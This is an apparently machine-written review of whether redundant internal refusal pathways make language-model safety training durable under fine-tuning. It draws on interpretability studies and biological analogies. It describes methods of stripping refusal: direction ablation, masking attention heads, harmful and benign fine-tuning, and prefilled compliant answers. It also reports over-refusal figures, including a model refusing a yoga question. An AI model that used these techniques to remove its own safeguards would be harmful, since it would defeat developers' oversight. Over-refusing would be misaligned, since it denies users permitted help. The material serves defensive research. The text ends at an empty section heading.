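# Redundant refusal mechanisms and the durability of safety training under fine-tuning

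## Refusal, fine-tuning and the question of backups

Refusal is when a language model declines to answer a request that its safety training marks as harmful. Developers add this behavior late in a model's development, and further training can remove it, often by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly every harmful test prompt and trained them on 100 additional examples, all harmless. In the worst case, the model then answered 85.7% of the harmful prompts. Researchers working on redundant refusal mechanisms study whether a model keeps refusing through more fine-tuning when several distinct internal mechanisms can each produce a refusal. Similarly, living things often survive losing a part because a copy of it (redundancy) or a different part with an overlapping function (degeneracy) takes over.

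### How a transformer builds a reply

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020).

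Each layer contains many attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between token positions, so that the vector at the end of "How do I pick a lock?" carries information about the lock and not just the question mark. The MLP works on each position separately and computes new information from the information already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate MLPs with the recall of facts, among other things, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. The model generates all its text, including refusals, one token at a time. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

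Heads and MLPs do not hand their results to one another directly. Each reads a running vector and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. If one sets aside a rescaling step, its value after layer L is a plain sum:

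h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(L) + MLP(L)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are what the heads and the MLP of layer k added.

The residual stream is a sum, so two heads in different layers can add the same signal. If someone deletes one head, the other can act as a backup because its contribution is still in the total. This isn't guaranteed, because every later component computes its output from what the earlier ones wrote, and an early deletion may change everything downstream. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what earlier layers have written. A refusal pathway is a set of components that can by itself turn a harmful request into a refusal, and a model may have one or several.

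### How developers train refusal in

A model does not refuse reliably after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers mostly add refusal through supervised examples, preference training, or both.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. The training minimizes the sum of −log p over the tokens of each reply, where p is the probability the model gives a token after the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful prompts whose target reply is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that when such pairs make up only about 5% of the data, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

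Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better. For a harmful prompt, the better reply is the refusal, and training makes it more probable relative to the other. Some methods first train a separate reward model on the pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) instead train the language model directly on the pairs.

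Researchers describe the result with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge that is usually another language model. Despite the name, the prompts need not contain any trick. Over-refusal is how often the model refuses harmless requests, and testers often measure it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Both numbers are needed because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

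In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models by several methods and measured both attack success and over-refusal. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 72.1% to 31.0% with supervised examples and to 0.0% with ORPO, but over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 36.0% and 31.6% respectively. A third version, trained on examples of reasoning about a request before deciding whether to answer it, had an attack success rate of 7.9% and an over-refusal rate of 0.8%.

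*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning on synthetic data, and found that all three change the MLP weights only minimally. If that also holds for full-sized chat models, it would help explain why a little more training can undo safety training.

### Three ways to lose a safeguard

Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to a large weight matrix W as a correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 16, B and A together hold less than 1% as many numbers as W. Limiting training to so few numbers does little to protect refusal. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models with public weights and graded the harmfulness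 of their replies from 0 to 1. After training on harmful data, the models averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA.

Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data, such as medical questions or computer code, and weakens refusal as a side effect. It usually does less damage than a deliberate attack. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues report an average score of 0.85 after malicious attacks and 0.35 after benign fine-tuning.

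Ablation means removing or overwriting a component of a model, or a direction in its residual stream, and observing what stops working. It requires access to the model's internals but no training examples of bad behavior. Researchers use it to find out what a behavior depends on. The usual target is the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose removal suppresses refusal. The change can last for a single run or be permanent. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defense against such edits, describes a permanent version that alters the weights once, by direct calculation.

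Unlearning is a different safeguard from refusal. Developers train a model to lose a piece of knowledge or a skill, so that it could not give useful help even if it complied. Relearning is later training that brings the knowledge or skill back. Fine-tuning can therefore undo either safeguard and leave the other intact.

Who can do these things depends on how the developer distributes the model. With open weights, anyone who downloads the file can do all three, and no one can recall it. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes such models, calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Developers can try the attack themselves before release, as OpenAI did in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned its open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

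A fine-tuning service gives its customers less access to the model. In the setup that *Antibody* (2026) describes, the user submits a dataset, and the provider runs the training and keeps full control of it. The user can include harmful examples, deliberately or unknowingly, but cannot ablate any part of the model. The provider can screen the data, alter the training or repair the model afterward.

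OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and will let existing active customers start new training jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted by a customer on its developer forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises hosted training of open models in which customers write the training loop, which puts them closer to the position of someone who has the weights.

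Hossain and colleagues point out that the only defenses that still apply to open-weight models are those the developer built into the model before release. Backup pathways would be one such defense.

### One pathway or three

Suppose two models, A and B, each refuse 98 of 100 harmful test prompts and wrongly refuse 3 of 100 harmless ones, so their attack success and over-refusal rates are the same. Model A refuses through a single pathway, while model B has three, any of which is enough to produce a refusal. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish the models because it is based only on their replies, which do not show how many pathways could have produced each refusal.

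Real models can score alike on a test and still differ internally. Nguyen and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one on plain supervised examples and one on examples with reasoning. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, their attack success rates were 35.3% and 36.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The internal signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers of the first model but rose gradually through the layers of the second. Their over-refusal rates also differed sharply (62.4% against 24.0%), so a wider set of tests would have distinguished the models, but it would not have shown how many refusal pathways either one had.

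If someone ablates one pathway, A, which has only one, stops refusing, while B, which has three, still refuses. It is much less clear whether B's extra pathways protect it against fine-tuning. Suppose a given amount of training has an even chance of disabling any one pathway. A then loses its refusals half the time. If B's pathways fail independently, B loses its refusals only when all three fail, which happens one time in eight. But if all three pass through the same late layer, and the training disables them by disrupting that layer, they fail together and B loses its refusals as often as A.

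Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers of their model, but a competing compliance signal rose higher and determined the output. They traced the switch mainly to the last layers. This is a reason to worry about layers that backup refusal mechanisms share, because a similar change there would override all the backups upstream.

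Ablation removes a part that somebody has chosen, while fine-tuning on harmful answers acts on whatever makes those answers improbable. In B, that means all three pathways at once. B might still take longer to break because there is more to undo. Since this is a difference of degree, the natural measure is durability, which is how much further training or editing the refusal survives, plotted against the attacker's budget.

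### Many places, working backups, durability

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three different claims as one: that a model represents refusal in many places, that it has backup mechanisms that work on their own, and that its refusal is durable.

There is good evidence that models have more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found a distinct direction in the model's activations for each. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But when the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, and the other directions did not compensate. Those directions supported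 other kinds of refusal, such as declining a request with missing information, which partly survived.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, make the same point about harmful requests alone. Although earlier work had shown that refusal involves several features, they raised the attack success rate on Llama3-8B from 2.5% to 92.0% by ablating a single direction. Model size may matter, since *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion weights or more. Even the result for the larger models doesn't show that they have backups, because several directions might each supply part of a refusal without any of them being sufficient alone.

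Coalson and Hong then tried to train backups into the model by repeatedly finding a refusal direction, blocking it along with all the earlier ones, and training the model to refuse anyway. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama3-8B raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. A comparison model, trained with only the latest direction blocked each time, also acquired several directions that could trigger a refusal when added, but removing them one after another steadily raised its attack success rate to 97%. A direction that can trigger a refusal is therefore not necessarily a backup, and researchers have to remove the other directions to find out whether it is.

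The inference that working backups make safety training durable is the least secure of all. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models, including one trained with ReFAT, a method that teaches a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is ablated. In every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74 while largely preserving general ability. The ReFAT model is imperfect evidence about backups, because resistance to one kind of ablation does not prove that a model has several pathways that are each sufficient for refusal. The Llama3-8B that Coalson and Hong trained more plausibly has several such pathways, but when the researchers wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for it and let it continue, the attack success rate was between 83.5% and 87.5%.

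## What biology means by backup: redundancy, degeneracy and compensation

Biologists have long removed parts of organisms to find out what still works without them. They distinguish several kinds of backup, and these distinctions apply fairly well to neural networks, but their findings about how well backups protect an organism apply only partly, because fine-tuning and biological damage are different.

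### Copies and substitutes

In biology, redundancy means that several identical parts do the same job. Degeneracy means that parts with different structures can do the same job under some conditions but behave differently under others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) compares a redundant system to a boat with two engines and a degenerate system to a boat with sails and oars. Bad fuel stops both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

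Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally made the case for this distinction in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), a review with examples ranging from the genetic code to the wiring of the brain. Genes specify each amino acid in a protein with a codon, a group of three genetic letters. There are 64 codons and only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons, and a mutation that swaps one codon for another with the same meaning leaves the protein unchanged. These synonymous codons are not equivalent in every situation. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) cites a 2013 finding that environmental stress brings out differences in how much protein bacteria make from them.

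The immune system has overlapping detectors. Humans have ten Toll-like receptors, proteins that respond to molecular patterns common among microbes. Each responds to its own range of patterns, and together they can detect most microbes, if not all. T cells, which recognize fragments of foreign proteins, overlap even more, since one fragment can activate many different lines of T cells. According to Tieri and colleagues, a system with one receptor for each target would use too much of the body's material, energy and time.

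Cells can break down glucose through glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, notes that either pathway can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell differ.

Edelman and Gally also pointed out that engineers usually avoid degeneracy. Engineers design each component for one function and add spare copies where failure would be serious. Nobody assigns functions to the components of a language model, and two attention heads almost never have identical weights after training. Any backups for refusal are therefore likely to be degenerate in the biologists' sense, even though researchers usually call them redundant.

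### A measure of degeneracy

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put a number on degeneracy in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They started from mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing tells an observer about another:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A, B) is the uncertainty about A and B taken together. If A and B are independent, their mutual information is zero.

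Mutual information does not show whether A affects B or the reverse. To find the direction, the experimenter injects random noise into some elements of the system and measures how much of it reaches the output. Kocaoglu and Alexander give the resulting measure of degeneracy in this form:

D(X; O) = Σ [ ⟨MI^P(X_k; O)⟩ − (k/n) · MI^P(X; O) ], summed over k = 1 to n

X is the whole system of n elements, and O is the set of elements whose activity counts as the output. X_k is a subset of k elements. The superscript P marks a measurement made under injected noise, and the angle brackets denote an average over all subsets of size k. The last term is the information k elements would share with the output if every element made an equal and separate contribution. Degeneracy is high when small subsets influence the output more than they would if contributions were equal and separate.

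A system of two elements shows how the sum works. The term for k = 2 is always zero, so degeneracy equals the term for k = 1. Suppose each element controls its own bit of a two-bit output. One element then shares one bit of information with the output and the pair shares two, so degeneracy is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. If either element can instead set the same single bit, one element shares one bit of information with the output and so does the pair, so degeneracy is 1 − ½ × 1 = ½.

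Two exact copies would also score ½ here, so distinguishing copies from substitutes requires a richer output. Tononi and colleagues found that their simulated neural networks had high degeneracy when many elements could affect the output in similar ways and also independently.

The measure is hard to use on large systems because it requires noise experiments on every subset of elements, and a system of 100 elements has about 10^30 subsets. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) raise this objection in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, and add that the companion measure of redundancy yields a single number without identifying the redundant elements. Kocaoglu and Alexander, who worked with networks of ten elements, call the calculation unfeasible for even moderately sized networks, and a large language model has thousands of attention heads.

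Albert and colleagues propose counting how many connections one could delete from a network's wiring diagram while leaving an equivalent route between the same points. Their method handles networks with thousands of nodes, but it would reveal little about a transformer, where every component can pass information to every later one through the residual stream. Almost all the connections would look redundant from the diagram alone.

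Kocaoglu and Alexander also found that a component that no longer works can look robust. When they cut connections in noise-free networks, the degeneracy score rose, probably because isolated elements had constant outputs and the measure does not separate constant outputs from well-protected ones. After they gave every element a small chance of changing state at random, the score fell with each cut, as it should.

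Li and Yi (2016), in *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II*, extended the degeneracy measure to networks described by differential equations and proved that, under certain conditions, a robust network has positive degeneracy. The theorem does not establish the converse, so even an accurate degeneracy score would not prove that a system is robust.

### Deleting genes one at a time and in pairs

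Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. More than twenty years ago, a consortium of laboratories deleted nearly all of them, one per strain. The cells could live without any one of about 5,000 genes, while about 1,000 were essential, according to *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*. *Predicting genetic interactions with random walks on biological networks* reports that when researchers silenced about 18,000 genes one by one in the roundworm *C. elegans*, only 10% of the experiments produced animals that could not survive.

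These figures do not mean that four out of five yeast genes have a backup. The laboratories grew their yeast on a rich medium, and *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* points out that some genes matter only under other conditions. A gene for digesting one nutrient looks dispensable when the medium supplies others.

Deleting genes in pairs gives better evidence. Two genes are synthetic lethal if the cell survives the loss of either one but dies when it loses both. By August 2007, researchers had recorded 9,376 such pairs among 2,348 yeast genes, according to *Mapping Genetically Compensatory Pathways from Synthetic Lethal Interactions in Yeast*.

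Such pairs are rare. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes a screen in which researchers combined mutations in 132 genes with about 4,700 single deletions and found nearly 4,000 combinations that killed or weakened the cell, or roughly one in 150 of those tested. Later screens were much larger, and the most complete map covers about 23 million pairs. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on that work, highlights the finding that essential genes have disproportionately many interactions and act as hubs.

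The pairs are also hard to predict. In an early large screen, the two genes in a pair tended not to encode proteins that physically interact. *Systematic approach for assessing whether undeletable chromosomal regions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* explains that the standard method also misses some pairs because it cannot combine deletions of two genes that lie close together on a chromosome.

Larger combinations are mostly too numerous to test. *Using Gene Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality Information* puts the number of double deletions among 3,912 yeast metabolic genes at about 7.5 million, and the same genes form about ten billion triples. If three genes can each do a job alone, deleting any two leaves the cell alive, so even an exhaustive test of pairs would miss the backup.

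Some of the surviving strains have a duplicate of the lost gene, created by an earlier copying error in the genome. In others the protection is spread over many different genes, which the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner calls distributed robustness. *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* cites an estimate that duplicates account for at least 25% of the deletions with no visible effect, and describes the data as preliminary. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, cite Wagner's 2005 review for the view that distributed effects account for more than half of the robustness of genes to mutation. The two estimates are compatible, and together they suggest that someone looking for a component's backup should look beyond the components that most resemble it.

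### Compensation after a loss

A backup may be active all along, or it may appear only after something else fails. In compensation, one component is lost and the remaining ones change in a way that restores the function. Something similar happens within a single run of a language model, and researchers call it self-repair.

Disabling a gene permanently (a knockout) should do at least as much harm as leaving it intact and reducing its product (a knockdown), but in many experiments it did less. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi et al., 2015) examines one such gene, *egfl7*, in zebrafish. Knockdowns caused severe defects in the blood vessels, while most fish with a disabled gene looked normal. Unlike the knockdown fish, the mutants had increased the activity of other genes, some of which could make up for the missing product.

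To test the objection that the knockdown chemicals were simply toxic, Rossi and colleagues also gave the chemical to the mutants. It affected them less than it affected normal fish, whereas toxicity alone would have harmed both groups equally.

*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy et al., 2019) proposes that cells can compensate for a damaged gene when they break down the faulty messenger RNA it often still produces. This breakdown appears to increase the activity of genes with similar sequences. Mutants that produced no RNA from the damaged gene lacked this response and had more severe defects. Whether a gene looked important therefore depended partly on how the researchers had disabled it.

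### One rhythm from many settings

The neuroscientist Eve Marder and her colleagues found degeneracy in a circuit of about a dozen neurons that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. These neurons fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit, varying the strength of its ion channels and synapses. Very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. According to Bernard's *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023), recordings from real animals also show similar rhythms despite differences in the underlying circuits.

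Stress can reveal the hidden differences. As the temperature rises, the rhythm stays stable in some animals and breaks down in others. A drug could also have uneven effects. Bernard imagines blocking one potassium current, which would disturb the rhythm in a circuit that relies on that current but might do nothing in a circuit with different settings.

Averaging the results would then mislead. Bernard compares this to an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4 and sometimes returns about 2 and sometimes about −2. The average is close to zero, which the machine never returns. Similarly, if a researcher trains ten language models in the same way and ablates the same component in each, an average loss of 30% of refusals could mean that every model lost some, or that three lost all and seven lost none.

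### Networked buffering

Whitacre and Bender explain how distributed robustness could arise without central control. In their account, each component has more than one function and shares only some of its functions with any other component. Suppose one protein can do tasks X and Y, and another can do Y and Z. If the cell needs less X and more Z, the first protein can move from X to Y, which frees the second to move from Y to Z. Spare capacity for X then supports Z, even though no protein does both. Longer chains work the same way, so a small reserve can support many unrelated tasks. They call this networked buffering.

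In a simulation that tested the idea, each gene produced a protein that could bind two kinds of target. Proteins that overlapped at all shared both targets in the redundant version but only one in the degenerate version. Although both versions had the same total capabilities, the degenerate systems withstood more damage, and their advantage grew with system size and the severity of the disturbance.

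Whitacre and Bender then allowed only proteins that shared a function with the lost one to respond. This ruled out chains, and the degenerate systems did no better than the redundant ones. They estimated that about half of the degenerate systems' robustness had come from indirect effects. Most individual adjustments were so small that an experimenter would have trouble detecting them.

The simulation shows that networked buffering can work, but its proteins automatically move to whatever task is unfilled. Cells have processes that can do something similar, whereas a language model with fixed weights can only respond within a single run, using computations already learned in training.

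### How backups fail

Backups can fail together if they depend on the same part. Tieri and colleagues describe many biological systems as bow ties, in which a wide range of inputs passes through a narrow core to produce a wide range of responses. The ten or so Toll-like receptors detect more than 20 kinds of microbial molecule, but their signals all pass through only four adaptor molecules on the way to activating more than 500 genes. Losing one receptor still leaves the others, but knocking out hub proteins in the core kills mice. Tieri and colleagues warn that an attacker who gains control of such a core can shut the system down or turn it against the organism.

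Backups also hide damage. A yeast strain that has lost one gene of a synthetic lethal pair can look healthy, even though losing the other would kill it. A language model with three refusal pathways could lose two of them during fine-tuning and still pass every refusal test, so its developers would see no change until further training disabled the third.

A backup may also work only in certain conditions, as the crabs' response to heat suggests. Whitacre discusses a theory that complex systems become robust mainly to the kinds of variation they often encounter. By analogy, refusal pathways that can replace one another on plainly worded English requests might not do so when the request is in another language or inside a long role-play.

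### Where the analogy breaks down

Organisms best withstand damage that is mostly random, such as mutations, which hit genes regardless of their function. Natural selection has had billions of years to favor lineages that survive mutations. Not all biological backup evolved because it was useful, and Whitacre and Bender think much degeneracy arose passively, but an organism that failed whenever a single gene broke would leave few descendants. Ordinary safety training has no comparable pressure because it rewards a model for refusing without testing whether it would still refuse after losing a component, so Coalson and Hong had to add that pressure deliberately.

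Yeast biologists remove one or two genes out of 6,000 and leave the rest unchanged. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers optimizes against refusal, and so against all its pathways at once. Benign fine-tuning falls between the two because it can also change many components at once but is not aimed at refusal.

After a cell loses a gene, changes in the activity of other genes can restore the lost function. Adjustment during harmful fine-tuning works in the opposite direction, because only the attacker's training changes the weights. Any new role that training gives a component will help the model comply.

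Biology's closest parallel to such an attacker is a pathogen, which evolves against the defenses it meets. Tieri and colleagues suggest that the weak points of bow ties may explain why organisms are vulnerable to such agents. Ablation resembles gene deletion quite closely, since both leave the other parts in place. The biological evidence is therefore a better guide to the effects of ablation on a model than to those of fine-tuning.

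### Three predictions

Single ablations will understate what matters for refusal, but only in models that have backups. Ay and Krakauer, who studied the robustness of information flow in networks, distinguish how much a node contributes to a function from how much the function changes when the node is removed. If the node has a good backup, its contribution can be large even though the change is close to zero. In the models where removing one direction was enough to make refusals of harmful requests collapse, the single ablation had already revealed a critical dependence.

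Joint ablations will reveal backups that single ones miss. In Kocaoglu and Alexander's ten-element networks, the measured degeneracy was highest when they disturbed about half the elements at once. They suggest that smaller disturbances did not expose some substitutes. A backup produces a joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects. If ablating one head raises the attack success rate by 2 points and ablating another raises it by 3, a rise of 60 points from ablating both would be strong evidence that each compensates for the loss of the other. The ablated model must still answer harmless requests sensibly, because removing enough components will break any behavior. The yeast screens suggest that such pairs will be rare, so researchers will need a way to choose candidates.

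Shared inputs will be the weak point. Every refusal pathway needs some signal that the request is harmful, and the pathways may all take it from the same earlier components. Pathways that share these components can fail together, as can pathways that share a late layer. Researchers could check this by measuring each pathway separately during fine-tuning. Pathways with a common weak point should fail at about the same time, and independent ones at different times.

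## Finding what carries refusal: directions, heads and weights

Researchers have to find refusal pathways before they can measure them one by one. They have searched at several levels, from directions in the residual stream down to individual weights, and the results are not fully consistent. In one study, a few dozen attention heads appear critical to refusal, while in another, removing the top-ranked heads has almost no effect. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

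### The refusal direction

Most of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. These tokens belong to the chat format and mark the start of the model's turn, so the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

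r = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and leaves what differs systematically between the two sets. Each pair of layer and position gives one candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues scored the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that did best on two causal tests while otherwise changing the model least.

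One test adds the direction to the activations of a harmless request, at the layer it came from:

h′ = h + r

The models then refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The other test removes the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

r̂ is r scaled to length one, and r̂ · h is how far h extends along it. If h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The researchers did this at every layer and every token, so that no later component could write the direction back. On 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused, refusals became much rarer and unsafe answers more common.

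Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction r is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Refusal could still have more than one pathway. If two separate sets of components both wrote along r, removing r everywhere would block both at once, and the result would look the same as if there were only one set.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in what they request and in that the model is about to refuse them, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula but contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. This comes closer to isolating the decision to refuse, although the refused prompts are probably also more harmful.

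*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes how Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a harmfulness direction from the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens after it. Their interventions showed that the two work as separate mechanisms. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, suppress refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) could predict the refusal decision from the activations of small Qwen models but found no single direction that controlled it.

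If recognition and refusal are separate steps, a search for backups has to cover both. But the harmfulness direction is easy to mismeasure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed this direction for small models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the last token of the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation along the direction. Of the harmful instructions used to compute it, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The direction may therefore have captured how the instructions ended more than whether they were harmful.

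### More than one direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single direction with a concept cone, a region of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0

The basis vectors b are orthogonal. The λs cannot be negative because every direction in the cone must strengthen refusal. The researchers found the vectors by optimization, drew 256 directions from each cone and measured the attack success rate after removing each direction. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

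The removal test suggests that the five directions are not backups for one another, even though they are at right angles. Each counts as part of the cone because removing it alone suppresses refusal. If the directions belonged to five pathways that were each sufficient, the other four would have kept the model refusing.

Two directions can be orthogonal and still depend on each other. Suppose an early head writes along b₁, and a later MLP reads b₁ and writes along b₂. Removing b₁ also removes b₂, because the MLP no longer receives its input. According to *Minionese*, the work on cones showed that researchers must account for nonlinear effects like this one, as well as linear ones, to identify truly distinct mechanisms.

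The directions may also differ in importance. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that several directions jointly control safety behavior after fine-tuning, and links the non-dominant ones to specific trigger tokens. A mechanism that depends on particular tokens could serve as a backup only for prompts that contain them.

Joad and colleagues found a distinct direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and compared their effects. They used a set of prompts, half of which the models refused before any direction was added. In all three models, adding any one of ten of the directions raised refusals to at least 88% on prompts that the models should refuse and at least 85% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the replies they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it is not human,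 while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. On a shared pool of prompts that the models had refused, removing a single category's direction flipped between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals, and fewer than 20% in 26 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. Removing the direction for safety refusals flipped at most 14.1%, although removing it in another test had sharply reduced refusals of safety prompts. Removing a direction that Joad and colleagues computed from all eleven categories flipped 69.5% to 87.1%. They infer that the categories share a common core. The result also shows that refusal can survive the removal of a direction simply because the researchers estimated that direction from too narrow a set of prompts.

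Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar shared core in refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions that the model cannot answer, such as those about invented people. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, pairing each prompt that called for a refusal with a nearly identical one that did not. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge cases, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety cases.

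Son and colleagues describe a process in which the model first commits to refusing and later layers supply the reason. If that is right, variety in the later layers offers little protection, because every refusal still depends on the same earlier commitment.

### The disagreement over attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, used the refusal direction to search for the heads behind it. They gave each head a score:

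s = |o · r| / ‖r‖

Here o is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, so s is the size of that output's component along the refusal direction. Because of the absolute value, a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes strongly for it. For each harmful prompt, they masked the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Masking even a moderate number made harmful answers much more frequent. In one example, masking 50 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads led it to answer a request that it normally refused.

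In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They ranked heads by how strongly each attended to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) while the model wrote its reply. Removing up to 20 of the top-ranked heads flipped at most one refusal in each of three models. Their attack, which diverts the attention of such heads instead of removing them, broke refusal far more often in two of the three models.

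| | Huang and colleagues | Srivastava and Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Output along the refusal direction | Attention to the system prompt |
| Choice of heads | Separate for each prompt | One list per model |
| Heads removed | Up to 200 | 5 to 20 |
| Test prompts | 50 | 50, of which the models normally refused 39 to 50 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text | A list of refusal phrases |
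| Models | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B, Qwen2-7B | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Result | A large rise in harmful answers | At most one refusal flipped per model |

Both teams tested Llama-3-8B, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the results. How each team ranked the heads probably matters most. Heads that write along the refusal direction are by definition close to the refusal decision, and masking them has part of the effect of removing the direction. Heads that read the system prompt may matter little when the request is plainly harmful, because safety training can teach a model to refuse without a system prompt telling it to.

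The number of heads matters too, since 20 heads are only about 2% of those in Llama-3-8B. The choice of judge may also matter. A judge that looks for phrases from a list counts a harmful answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology. It would also have misclassified some of the replies in Huang and colleagues' experiment. With 200 heads masked, 46% of Qwen-7B's answers were apologies for not understanding the question, which Huang and colleagues attribute to confusion and do not count as a recovery of safety.

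Srivastava and Panda explain their result by compensation in the residual stream, which would be a form of self-repair. That is possible, but refusal would also survive if the heads they removed had never carried it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could apply both rankings to the same model, remove the same number of heads with each, and use the same judge. They would also have to check whether the remaining components changed their output after the heads were removed.

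Where the "safety heads" appear also depends heavily on how heads are ranked. Huang and colleagues found the important heads mainly in the middle and upper layers, whereas nine of Srivastava and Panda's top 20 in Llama-3-8B were in the first layer.

### Components and weights

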